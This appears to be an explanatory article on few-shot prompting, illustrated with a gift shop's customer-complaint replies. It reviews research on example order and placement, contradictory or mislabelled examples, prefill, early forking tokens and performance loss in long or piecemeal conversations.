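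Models can also copy the content of an example when they should copy only its form. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four examples, then asked it to complete factual statements such as "Obama was born in". The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2 per cent of the time, but one of those answers was correct for only 24.7 per cent of the statements.

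The gift shop's three consistent replies carry the same risk because of their promises. A model that copied one along with the tone might answer the complaint about the late birthday present like this (an invented reply):

> Oh, I'm so sorry, and for a birthday too. A new one is on its way. You should have it by Monday.

It has the warmth and short sentences the owner wanted, so a reader judging only the tone would approve it, but nobody has posted a new one.

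The owner can avoid this by keeping the form constant and varying the content, especially how each complaint turns out:

| Earlier complaint | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| My mug arrived cracked. | Oh, what a shame. A new one is on its way. Keep the old one for pens. |
| The card was missing from my parcel. | I'm so sorry about the card. I don't know yet what went wrong. I'll look into it today and write to you tonight. |
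| Can I return these earrings? I've only worn them once. | I'm sorry, but we can't take back earrings after someone has worn them. I know that's disappointing. If the clasp ever breaks, I'll mend it for free. |

Now one customer gets a replacement, one gets an "I don't know" and one gets a refusal. The replies are still all warm and plainly worded, so the model is most likely to copy those features. But each reply is also exactly three sentences long and expresses sympathy, so the model may express sympathy even to a customer who writes to thank the shop.

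The variety isn't contradictory, because each complaint explains its outcome. Another Google guide, *Prompt design strategies*, also avoids an accidental pattern by varying its examples. Its prompt asks Gemini to choose the better of two explanations. The shorter explanation is the right choice in both examples, but it comes second in one and first in the other. The only pattern that fits both is to prefer the shorter explanation, and Gemini chose the shorter one when asked about snow. If the shorter explanation had come second both times, the examples would have supported "choose the second" equally well.

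### The order of the examples

The order of the examples can affect a model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four examples of film-review sentiment in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 93.4 per cent.

They traced much of this to two biases, one towards answers that were common among the examples and one towards answers that came near the end. The second could outweigh the first. After three positive examples and a final negative one, nearly 90 per cent of the model's predictions were negative.

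Their remedy was to measure the bias and divide it out. They replaced the review with text that has no sentiment, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. The corrected score for a label is

score(label) = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A").

In one prompt from "Calibrate Before Use", the model rated the input "N/A" 61.8 per cent positive, although it has no content to judge. The paper's method corrects for this bias by dividing each label's probability for a real input by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 60 per cent for positive and 40 for negative. The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618, or about 0.97, and 0.40/0.382, or about 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. Across a range of tasks, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. For longer answers it adjusts only the first token, so it would do little for a text such as a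 letter.

In the same year, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) that the order of the examples in a prompt could make the difference between nearly the best results of the time and random guessing. The problem affected models of every size they tested, and an order that worked well for one model didn't carry over to another.

Recent measurements show smaller effects. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, mostly on open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when the order changed and about 2.3 points when the examples changed. With ten orders, a standard deviation of two points usually means a gap of around six points between the best and the worst. For GPT-5 Nano, the only commercial model in the study, order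 mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. On tasks where the model had to write out a solution, the choice of examples mattered more.

Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order of the examples by trying 64 to 128 orders on about 250 questions with known answers, which takes at least 16,000 test runs. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than an average one for another set. The shop owner has only three examples and therefore six possible orders, so she can spread her test replies across all of them.

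The position of the whole block of examples also matters. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in a fixed order, moved them around the prompt, and averaged the accuracy of ten open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of the system message | 68.9% |
| End of the system message | 69.5% |
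| Start of the user's message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Placing the examples in any of the three positions before the question gave almost the same result, but placing them after it lost most of the benefit. The score without examples is surprisingly low for models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing how to present an answer. The best position also varied by task and model. Llama-3-70B tended to do best with the examples at the start of the user's message, while the smallest model did best with them in the system message.

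Not all models are biased towards recent examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* replaced 28 of the 32 examples with edited sentences and compared different positions for them. Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited sentences came last, nearest the question, scoring 58.1 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first, scoring 85.2 per cent, and reached 92.8 per cent when they came last. A rule such as "put your best example at the end" could therefore help one model and hurt another.

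### How developers advise choosing them

Anthropic and Google agree on much of this, but not on how many examples to use or whether they can replace instructions.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A few well-made examples | Experiment, as too few may have no effect and too many can cause overfitting |
| Variety | Close to the real use, covering unusual cases | Specific and varied |
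| Labelling | Tags around each example and around the whole set | Similar tags, and prefixes such as "Text:" and "The answer is:" |
| Formatting | Consistent, descriptive tag names | The same throughout, including spaces, line breaks and separators |

In an older version of the guide on its documentation site, Anthropic recommended three to five examples and said that more would improve performance. The current guide omits both statements. Models have changed in the meantime, but Anthropic doesn't explain the edit.

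The older guide also shows how much a single example can change a model's output. When asked to sort customer feedback into categories, Claude first gave each comment one category and a few sentences of explanation. The second prompt included one sample comment with two categories and no explanation. Claude then gave several comments two categories and left out the explanations, though the prompt didn't directly ask for either change. The second prompt also mentioned the overworked support team, so the example may not fully explain the changes.

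Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training data so closely that it handles new data badly. Google uses the word for replies that stick too closely to the examples in the prompt. Google gives no figures, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's steady gains from long lists of examples suggest that the number of examples alone isn't the problem. A list is more likely to cause overfitting when its examples are too similar.

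Google's two guides differ on whether examples need instructions. *Include few-shot examples* recommends always adding clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples and says developers can remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Keeping the instructions is safer for a letter, since it is hard to find three replies that rule out every unwanted pattern. Google also advises showing the pattern to follow instead of one to avoid, so the owner should not include the legal notice, even as an example of what to avoid.

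None of this research measured kindness, so the owner will have to test whether her samples taught it. She could try an invented complaint about a memorial candle that arrived the day after the funeral. A model that has learned only the form may reply with three cheerful sentences and suggest a use for the box. Another complaint about a cracked mug wouldn't reveal this problem, because a model that had learned only to write three short, sympathetic sentences would handle it well.

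## How much one contradictory example costs

The shop's old letters may not all sound like Jo. Suppose a temp once answered a complaint in the style of a solicitor, and that reply is one of the three samples in the prompt. With two samples encouraging warmth and one discouraging it, the prompt should steer the model towards warmth less strongly. How much less depends on how models combine conflicting examples.

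### Adding disagreement to the formula

The belief formula from Bigelow and colleagues has no term for a dissenting example, because all of theirs agreed. The extension below is an illustration, not one of their results, though it follows from their rule of penalising a concept for each answer that conflicts with it. If *k* of *N* examples point the other way, *k* answers conflict with the target and the other *N* − *k* conflict with its complement. The difference is *N* − 2*k*, so with the same discount for longer contexts,

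log-odds = *b* + γ(*N* − 2*k*)*N*^(−α).

The 2 is there because a contrary example takes away one piece of evidence for the target and adds one against it. With the values used earlier (*b* = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), sixteen consistent examples bring the target exactly to 50 per cent. This is what happens as some of the sixteen change sides:

| Contrary examples out of 16 | Log-odds | Probability of the target |
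|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 8 | −4 | 2% |

Each contrary example lowers the log-odds by half a point, but the drop in percentage points depends on the starting probability. With 64 examples, a single contrary one would lower the probability only from 98.2 to 97.7 per cent.

Removing a contrary example takes less work than adding enough good ones to offset it. The fifteen good examples alone give 47 per cent. If the contrary one stays in, the writer needs four more good ones to get back to 50 per cent.

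The gift shop has only three samples, so the formula predicts a steep drop. In the invented figures, three warm replies raised the pass rate from 30 to 80 per cent. If the solicitor's letter replaces one of them, the predicted rate is 47 per cent, whereas the two remaining warm replies alone would give 73 per cent.

### One wrong example among four, six or eight

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) directly measured how much a contrary example hurts a model's performance. They needed tasks that a model can't do without examples, so that its prior knowledge wouldn't help it spot the wrong one.

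In the first task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which. One prompt contains 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by 6 ? 3 for the model to solve. Three of the examples show addition and one shows subtraction. The right answer is 9, and a model that follows the subtraction example answers 3. The second task uses invented words. "Zandolex" means purple in three phrases and blue in a fourth, and the model has to say what colour a new zandolex object is.

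The researchers tested two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion. Without examples, the models got 32 to 42 per cent of the sums right, close to the one third expected from guessing the operation, and at most 8 per cent of the invented words. Four correct examples raised accuracy to between 82 and 99 per cent. The researchers then corrupted one example at each position in turn, in prompts with four, six or eight examples. The four-example prompts alone provided 720 comparisons on the sums and 1,200 on the words.

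Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across all cases, with the largest drop, 58 points, on the sums. It still fell when seven of eight examples were correct and only one was wrong. The losses also depended on where the wrong example appeared, although every example in these tasks is equally informative.

Among the sums that turned from right to wrong, 81 per cent of Qwen3-4B's new answers and 71 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B's followed the wrong example's rule. If the models had chosen one of the two wrong operations at random, at most half would have done so. The problem persisted in the Qwen3 models even though thinking mode let them reason before answering. However, the prompt didn't warn the models that an example might be wrong, so they had to decide for themselves how to treat an exception.

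### How the wrong rule reaches the answer

A language model processes its context in a stack of layers, each refining the activations from the one below. Jiao and colleagues used two tools to trace the competing rules through the layers.

The first tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers trained one probe per operation to detect whether any example used it. In early and middle layers, the probes detected both the correct rule and the corrupted one. This is limited evidence that the rules compete, since a probe trained to detect subtraction in the examples should respond when one of them shows subtraction.

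The other tool, the logit lens, converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. For this test, the prompt asked the model to name the operation. The probabilities of both rules stayed low until the late layers, then rose sharply. In the final stage shown for one set of prompts, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 with clean examples. With one corrupted example, its probability fell to 0.39, and the wrong rule had 0.22. The wrong rule therefore received 36 per cent of the two rules' combined probability, though only a quarter of the examples followed it.

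Jiao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. An attention head is a component that controls how much the model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. The researchers scored every head on how much attention it gave to an example's position and how much its output changed when they corrupted the example there. They used the product of the two to identify what they call vulnerability heads, which they found mainly in early and middle layers. These heads make the model susceptible to wrong examples at positions that already receive too much attention.

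Susceptible heads act later, when the model settles on an answer. A head's score measures how much its support for the correct rule, relative to the corrupted one, drops when one example is wrong. If this account is right, switching off either kind of head should make the model more accurate on corrupted prompts. The researchers switched off the five, eight or ten highest-scoring heads. This table gives the best of the three results for each model, as a relative improvement in accuracy on the sums.

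| Model | Vulnerability heads off | Susceptible heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Switching off ten random heads lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent, so the chosen heads do matter. But a relative gain of 11.1 per cent would only raise a model's accuracy from 60 to about 67 per cent, and choosing the best of three settings makes the results look better than they are. For Qwen3-4B, the model whose mistakes followed the wrong example most often, the heads account for very little of the damage. Switching off vulnerability heads also reduced the variation between positions by only 12 to 23 per cent.

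The late stage seems to be more general. Ten of Qwen3-4B's twenty most susceptible heads were the same for the sums and the invented words, compared with four of its twenty most vulnerable heads.

### Equal votes or unequal ones

These losses are larger than we would expect if every example counted equally. Qwen3-4B got 37 per cent of the sums right with no examples and 99 per cent with four. If we treat those figures as probabilities, the extended formula predicts 88 per cent with one of the four corrupted. Jiao and colleagues also used greedy decoding, and a model that always takes the most probable rule would still choose the correct one. For the answer to change, the corrupted example usually has to outweigh all the others in that prompt or cause an early mistake in the written reasoning.

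This is compatible with the idea that models add up evidence, because the examples may have unequal weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this on a model's function vector, a pattern of activations that represents the task in the prompt. Adding this pattern to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples can make it perform the task. They measured the vector that each example produces when the model can attend only to that example and the new input, then tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum. The sum closely matched the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction.

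Among ordinary examples, later ones tended to get more attention, though less so in longer prompts. When two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task, attention shifted towards those that fitted only the right task. Wang and colleagues did most of this work on Gemma-2-2B, and they studied ambiguous examples, not contradictory ones. A contradictory example can be clear, as 7 ? 2 = 5 is, so a preference for clear examples may give it no less weight than the rest.

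Uneven weights change the illustration considerably. If the one contrary example among sixteen gets three times the average weight, and the others share the rest, the probability of the target falls to 18 per cent, as if three equally weighted examples had been contrary. If it gets half the average weight, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. A writer who doesn't know the weights can't tell how large the drop will be.

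Older experiments suggest that models can also divide their predictions between tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt. A small model they trained on one task at a time gave two tasks roughly equal probability when each had half of the examples. Larger Qwen-1.5 models matched the mix more closely than smaller ones, but still far from perfectly. When one prompt contained equal numbers of additions answered in numerals, English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 70B gave the numeral a probability of 52 per cent and the other answers between 11 and 22 per cent each.

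If one example in eight is contrary, a model that matches the mix gives the contrary task a probability of 12.5 per cent, and would do the same with ten in eighty. The formula treats the examples as evidence about a single task, so the same ratio favours the majority task more strongly as the number of examples grows. Neither matching nor the formula explains a loss of 58 points. Sampling from a matched mix would produce losses of about 25, 17 and 12.5 points with one wrong example in four, six and eight. Jiao and colleagues found a similar average loss of 16 points, though this may be a coincidence because they used greedy decoding.

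Xiong and colleagues also found that the model tends to stop mixing tasks after the first token and continue with only one. The same may happen with tone. The owner's mixed samples would then produce some warm letters and some legalistic ones, but few that blend the two. She would need to sample several replies to see the problem.

### When several examples are wrong

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, studied decision models, which choose among given options for a piece of text and estimate how likely each one is. In one test, Bodner used easy questions with three examples supporting the right option, then mislabelled the examples one at a time. The main model, TypeSafe's Jev, was about 92 per cent accurate before any labels were changed. Its accuracy fell by 2.9 points with one wrong label, 11.4 with two and 38.2 with three.

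An S-shaped curve would explain some of this acceleration, since a model near 100 per cent accuracy can lose some evidence with little effect on its answers. But the drops still grow when the accuracies are converted to log-odds. They are roughly 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3, each about twice the one before. This fits badly with a fixed effect per wrong example, though it is suggestive at best, because accuracy over many questions only roughly reflects a model's own probabilities.

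Bodner also found that deleting examples caused a smaller drop than relabelling them, by 13.1 points averaged over one, two and three changed examples. This agrees with the formula, which implies that it is better to remove an odd example than to outweigh it with others. The drop was 13.2 points larger when the wrong labels all pointed to one rival option than when they were spread over several. A simple model that adds up the evidence, fitted to earlier results, predicted only about half of that difference.

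The contradictory set from the start has one kind reply, one legalistic and one jokey. The extended formula counts both bad replies against warmth and predicts a worse result than having no samples. If Bodner's result carries over to tone, two legalistic replies would do more harm than one legalistic and one jokey, because the two legalistic replies would support the same alternative to warmth.

### Whether larger models have the same weakness

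The four models Jiao and colleagues tested were small, and tests on larger ones give mixed results. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples of a hidden rule and asked for the rule as a short Python program. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program got all ten new cases right. The puzzles included the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and list operations such as sorting or filtering. This table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when up to three of the ten examples were wrong.

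| Model and puzzle | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |

One wrong example halved DeepSeek-V3's score on the Caesar cipher and raised GPT-4o's by seven points. On the list puzzles, both models' scores fell steadily. The wrong examples contained random characters or numbers, so they didn't support any rival rule, and the prompt included a warning that some examples might contain noise. DeepSeek-V3's score may instead have fallen because the model looked for a rule that fitted every example, in which case a single exception would rule out the correct one.

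The averages also hide changes in both directions, as they did with reworded questions. In one setting, adding wrong examples left accuracy unchanged but changed the result for 30 per cent of the individual puzzles.

More recent models share at least part of the weakness. Bodner took the collection from which the prompt drew its examples and replaced some of the labels with plausible wrong ones. Changing 10 per cent of the labels lowered Jev's score by only 1.8 points, and the examples still clearly helped. Changing 30 per cent lowered it by 7.0 points and lowered the scores of six other decision models by 12.6 on average. Four of those six did clearly worse than with no examples. A chat model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family lost 11.7 points on the one dataset where Bodner tested it. Contrary examples seem to be a minor problem for these models when they are occasional and there are many good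 ones, but a serious problem when they are frequent.

The weakness may come more from how models are trained than from their basic design. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) uses small transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on a simple classification task. They could still classify new cases perfectly with 20 per cent of the labels in the context flipped, and did well with 40 per cent flipped. These models had only one kind of task to learn, whereas for a language model an odd example may be a sign that the task is different.

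### Marking the bad example as bad

A bad example doesn't have to contradict the good ones if the prompt labels it as bad. On the evidence view, a legalistic letter headed "How not to reply" is evidence that the prompt's writer wants something different. Even with the label, the model can still copy the letter's cold phrases, because they are in its context.

In mathematics, showing a model incorrect answers beside correct ones, labelled as such, seems to help. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) tests prompts that do this without explaining what went wrong. On average, models did better with these prompts than with ones that included explanations, and much better than with ordinary worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. They also did better than with prompts that added more, and more varied, correct examples.

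The proportion of wrong examples also matters. *C-ICL* (2024) tested this on extracting names and relationships from text, keeping the total number of examples fixed and varying how many were wrong. With CodeLlama-7B, performance at first rose as wrong examples replaced right ones, then fluctuated. The paper suggests that too many wrong examples make it hard for the model to tell the good examples from the bad ones. The wrong examples also made the prompt longer, which may itself have lowered performance.

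Google illustrates its advice against bad examples with two prompts. In the first, the instruction is not to end haiku with a question, and the only example the model can imitate is a haiku that does. The second instead asks for haiku that end with an assertion and includes one as an example. Neither prompt pairs a bad example with a good one, whereas in the mathematics study every wrong answer had a right one next to it. Google's advice is therefore sensible for a bad example on its own, but less informative about matched pairs.

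Labels can fail badly when a model learns from examples through training instead of the prompt. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained a small model on insecure code marked "DO NOT USE". The model reproduced the warnings but still wrote insecure code 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent after training on the same kind of code without warnings. Training can benefit from bad examples if the method treats them differently from good ones. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on right and wrong answers, and finds that the wrong answers improve accuracy far more. In a prompt, only the wording and layout can separate good examples from bad ones.

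The shop owner could try it with the cracked mug (an invented pair):

> **Low-rated reply:** We acknowledge receipt of your correspondence. Claims for damage in transit are subject to assessment.
>
> **Top-rated reply:** Oh, what a shame. A new one is on its way. Keep the old one for pens.

The two labels come from *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024), which also tests a way to keep the bad reply out of the final prompt. A model first compares the good and bad samples and writes an instruction based on the difference, and the final prompt contains only that instruction. For the mug, the instruction might be "Say sorry before anything else, and don't mention terms or claims." The prompt would then steer the model away from the style of the solicitor's letter without including any of the letter's sentences for it to copy. *Failures Are the Stepping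 Stones to Success* (2025) also keeps bad examples out of the prompt, using them only to find better good examples to show.

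## Whether the opening sets the direction, and how long it lasts

The shop owner can keep the solicitor's letter out of her prompt, but the model may still write one like it if its reply happens to open stiffly. A prompt writer therefore has to think about both the start of the prompt and the start of the reply. Either could strongly influence what follows, and that influence could fade as the conversation gets longer.

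### Why the first words might matter most

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | prompt) = P(*y*₁ | prompt) × P(*y*₂ | prompt, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The first token affects the probability of every later token. On the evidence view, the model's first sentence is also evidence of what kind of letter this is, like the frame about Jo and her neighbours. A base model has no separate record of which words it wrote, so a stiff opening can lead to more stiff sentences, each making the next more likely to be stiff.

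The effect of supplying a warm opening depends on how closely the rest of the letter follows it. Suppose 30 per cent of the model's letters open warmly and the rest open stiffly. If 90 per cent of the warm openings and 10 per cent of the stiff ones lead to warm letters, 34 per cent of all letters end up warm, and supplying a warm opening every time would raise that to 90 per cent. If those rates are instead 50 and 30 per cent, the same opening would raise the share only from 36 to 50 per cent.

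An opening's influence may also fade as the opening becomes a smaller share of the context. The 19-word frame about Jo makes up about 2 per cent of the context after ten exchanges of a hundred words each.

### Scenes and roles

A scene-setting paragraph describes a situation and leaves the model to infer how people write in it. A role in the system message names the writer, as in "You are Jo, who runs a small gift shop." In a post-trained model, either one competes with the assistant character that the developer trained into the weights.

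*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can adopt a role incompletely. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. Models typically took on roles such as researcher or lawyer while still identifying themselves as AIs. After the researchers shifted Qwen's activations away from its default character, it answered the same prompt as an economist born in São Paulo. These questions were about identity, so the role may still have changed how the model would discuss economics. But the result fits the idea that a default persona stays active when the context sets another. A model given Jo's role might sound like Jo and still end with an assistant's offer of further help.

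A frame can come after other text in the context. For prompts with 20,000 tokens or more of documents, Anthropic advises developers to put the documents near the top, with the instructions, examples and question below them. It reports that this improves performance on all its models but gives no figures. If the advice is right, a frame needs to come before the reply but may work less well if a lot of text separates them.

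### The withdrawal of prefill

Prefill is the most forceful kind of opening because it fixes the first words of the reply instead of making them more likely. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing a format and keeping a character consistent. In the guide's code sample, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer starts the answer with a sentence that breaks off at "it would be green because", so Claude can do little except explain the choice.

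In a later version of the guide, Anthropic showed Claude extracting the details of a smart-home device as JSON. Without prefill, Claude introduced the JSON, repeated the details in a list underneath and offered more help. When the developer started the response with an opening brace, Claude wrote the rest of the JSON and nothing else. The brace works because ordinary English sentences don't begin with one, so an introduction becomes a very unlikely continuation.

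Another example comes fifty turns into a conversation with Claude as Sherlock Holmes. When the user asked about a muddy shoe, Claude broke character and began "As an AI assistant". When the developer started the reply with "[Sherlock Holmes]", Claude stayed in character and traced the mud to Hampstead Heath. Anthropic labels the first version as having no role prompt and the second as having one, so the role prompt may explain part of the difference. Each version is a single reply that Anthropic chose as an illustration.

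Anthropic stopped accepting prefill on the last assistant message with Claude Mythos Preview and the Claude 4.6 models, and requests that include it now return an error. Anthropic said it made the change because models had become more intelligent and better at following instructions. It had never offered prefill together with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons before replying, and several current Claude models always have thinking on. This may have been another reason, though Anthropic doesn't mention it.

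The company suggests these replacements:

| Use of prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format or a label | Ask for the format, or use a feature that restricts replies to a set structure. For labels, a tool that accepts only the valid ones also works. |
| Skipping the introduction | Tell the model to respond directly, and delete any introduction that slips through. |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | Quote the end of the interrupted text in a user message and ask the model to continue. |
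| Refreshing the context in a long conversation | Put the reminder in the user's message, or supply it through a tool or when software condenses the conversation. |

None of these guarantees the first words of a letter. The shop owner can ask for a reply that begins "Oh, I'm so sorry", and a current model will probably comply, but an instruction is less reliable than prefill was. Developers can still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so the owner could add a finished exchange in which Jo answers another customer. This is effectively a few-shot example in chat form.

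### Where a reply changes course

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking" tokens, where the distribution of likely final answers changes abruptly, in replies from GPT-3.5, now a very old model. If the opening of a reply settled its outcome, these tokens would appear only among the first few. The researchers took one reply to each question and went through it token by token. At each position, they listed up to ten tokens that had at least a 5 per cent chance of coming next, and had the model finish the reply 30 times from each one. A second model then extracted the final answers.

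In one case, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token. There the model wrote "Mia", and Mia Sara became the almost certain answer. In a mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

The table shows how many replies contained at least one abrupt change, using about thirty questions per task.

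| Task | Replies with an abrupt change | Where the changes tended to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | – |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | Near the start and near the end |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 30% | In the middle and near the end |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | In the middle |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | Near the end |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | In the middle |
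| Writing a story | 7% | Too few to tell |

Forks clearly exist, but many of them come well after the opening, often where the model commits to a step in its reasoning. Prefilling the first sentence would settle only the early forks.

The story task is the closest to writing a letter, and it had very few forks. The model continued from a given first sentence and finished with one of two given endings. In most replies without forks, on any task, the model favoured one outcome throughout. The prompt may therefore have determined most of the endings before the model began writing. But the researchers recorded only which ending the model chose, so changes in tone along the way wouldn't have counted as forks.

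Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the average chance of finishing a reply without sampling a token that would greatly change the likely answer. It was between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. Even a 1 per cent chance of sampling such a token at each of 100 steps leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding them all. The researchers note that a person who said "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story would correct the slip, but a language model might carry on with a story about a hole. GPT-3.5's rates probably don't apply to models that reason before they reply, because those models have more opportunity to plan.

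Research on activation steering provides some evidence that models commit early to a direction. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a reply's first few tokens whether steering would work. They generated 1.4 million replies from three small models, steering towards 150 targets that ranged from using emojis to writing as a caring peer. Another model labelled each reply as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. The researchers then trained a classifier that compared the model's activations with and without steering over the first six tokens.

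On targets absent from its training data, the classifier reached an F1 score of around 0.7, averaged over the three labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a classifier misses cases or labels them wrongly. The first two tokens supplied more than 75 per cent of the information it used. The classifier was best at identifying steering that was too strong, and it labelled 20 to 37 per cent of successful steering as too weak.

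The study doesn't show that the first two tokens decide the outcome. Fan and colleagues applied the same push at every token, so the early activations may only reflect how the model responds to a push that continues throughout the reply. The classifier also had no data from after the sixth token. For prompts, the study suggests an experiment more than a conclusion. With little compute, a developer could sample just the first sentence of many replies and check how well it predicts the rest.

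### When a model continues its own mistakes

A model's earlier replies can act like examples in the prompt, so if they contain errors, the most likely continuation may be another error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one slip didn't make every later answer count as a mistake.

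Long tasks go wrong even when a model is equally reliable at every step. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps. This is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers wrote the conversation history themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

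When the history contained no errors, the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors to the history, and larger models were no less affected than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect has the same cause as learning from examples, because in both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. They also found the effect in more realistic tests of AI agents.

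Switching on thinking removed the problem in Qwen3 models, which were then equally accurate whether their history was correct or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and towards getting the task right, or the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. For models without thinking, removing old turns helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

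Most leading models now reason before answering, so the original result is probably out of date. However, current Claude models adjust how much they reason, and Anthropic says they usually answer easy questions directly. It is also unclear whether reasoning prevents drift in tone. A model can recalculate a sum and ignore an earlier wrong total, but a letter's stiff tone isn't an error in the same sense, so reasoning may not correct it.

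### When a request arrives in pieces

People often spread a request over several messages, so a model may start writing before it knows what they want. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving mathematics problems and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces. One instruction began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later pieces gave the number of snowballs Jay needed, how fast he made them and how quickly they melted. Another model played the user and supplied at most one piece per turn.

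Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across 15 models. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Stronger models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about as much as weaker ones.

The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from consistency:

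aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, and unreliability more than doubled. The same instruction could succeed in one run and fail in the next, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. At temperature zero, the gap was still around 30 points.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too soon, guess at missing details and keep relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the facts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns compared with those in between. This supports the idea that openings matter, but it suggests that the latest message does too.

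The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result, but the tasks differ. Every turn of the running-total task contained all the information the model needed, whereas in Laban's test even a model that reasoned carefully in the first turn had to ask for missing information or guess it. The reasoning models' replies were also 33 per cent longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

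The problem is smaller in newer models, but it remains. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used nearly the same set of tasks. This table shows the average loss, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the instruction arrived in pieces.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
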